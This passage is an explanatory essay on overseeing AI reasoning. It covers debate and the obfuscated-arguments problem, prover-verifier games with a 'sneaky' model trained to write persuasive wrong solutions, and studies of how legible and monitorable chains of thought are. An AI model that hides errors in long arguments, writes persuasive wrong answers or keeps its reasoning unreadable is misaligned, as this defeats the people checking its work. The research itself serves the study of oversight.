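Dividing up the work succeeds only if someone can find the faulty part. Research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, showed how this can fail. In the original proposal, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides which one won. The judge doesn't have to read all of a long argument. The honest debater points out the part that is wrong, the dishonest one defends it with smaller claims, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

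Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, a debate can isolate the mistake in ten rounds, provided the honest debater can always say which half of the remaining steps contains it. A judge who checked ten steps at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way to defeat this procedure. The dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater is confident that the conclusion is false but can only say that some step must be wrong. This may look evasive to the judge, because every step she examines seems fine.

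For example, a debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime, arguing that no number in one range divides it, none in the next range does, and so on. The claim about each range rests on claims about smaller ranges, and eventually on single divisions that a judge could check with a calculator. A quick test may show that the number is not prime without revealing what divides it. An honest opponent would then know that one of the claims is false, but finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

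In this example she could show the judge the quick test instead. An expert whose confidence came from long experience, like Kulveit's Go master, would have nothing similar to show. The judge also can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument in which the debaters fail to agree on a weak step, because many honest arguments are long, and a dishonest opponent could always claim that they contain a mistake somewhere.

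Obfuscated arguments are a more serious objection to small-volume tests than the two-term description of a 256-layer network, where the reader could see that she had no definition of f1 or f2. In an obfuscated argument, every definition is available, each step is short, and the judge reads only a few lines. She still can't reach a sound verdict, because that depends on hundreds or millions of steps she hasn't seen.

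Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so the honest side can express doubt without locating a specific mistake. They proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win with little more computation than a dishonest one. The main condition, roughly, is that the answer mustn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An argument that fails if any one of a million steps is slightly doubtful would not meet it. The proof is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish how well a human judge would do.

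### How well people check written reasoning

Measuring whether people can tell right explanations from wrong ones is much easier when the answers are known. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems. They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. Its written solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from a model with less of this training.

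The researchers then trained a model against a smaller one that predicted whether a solution was correct. Sometimes they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted (the "helpful" version), and sometimes for wrong solutions that it accepted (the "sneaky" version). As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful version's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky version's.

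The experiment supports the idea that a weaker checker can stand in for a human reader who is short of time. But the same training produced both clearer correct solutions and more persuasive wrong ones. A reader who didn't know which version had written a solution might have gained little overall, and the two effects could cancel out in the planted-error score above. The problems were also at school-textbook level, so a determined reader could have solved them herself.

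By 2025, many language models wrote long passages of reasoning before they answered, and researchers began to ask whether people could read them. Arun Jose examined 14 such models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that most of them, apart from Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that was hard or impossible to follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less readable on harder questions. The unreadable parts seem to have helped, since accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from the readable parts alone. But when Jose sampled several attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right.

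Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), score a model's reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person could follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A readable passage can still skip the decisive step. They found high scores for several leading models on difficult questions. This is more encouraging than Jose's result, but a language model did the scoring from written instructions, and it might easily follow text that would exhaust a person.

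Studies that asked people directly give less reason for confidence. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained models on several kinds of written reasoning and had 100 people rate how interpretable each kind was. Training on the original reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 produced the best-performing models, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable. Ratings have the weaknesses described earlier, but these agree with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that text that helps a model get the right answer may be hard for readers to follow.

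Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg ran a more demanding test in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They altered steps in a model's reasoning to find which earlier steps influenced a later one, then asked people to pick the influential step from four options. People were right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could presumably understand the individual sentences, but they may have struggled partly because the text didn't faithfully reflect how the model worked. A reader who can't tell which steps a conclusion depends on, which was the first thing Van Nostrand asked a writer to show her, doesn't know which steps to check.
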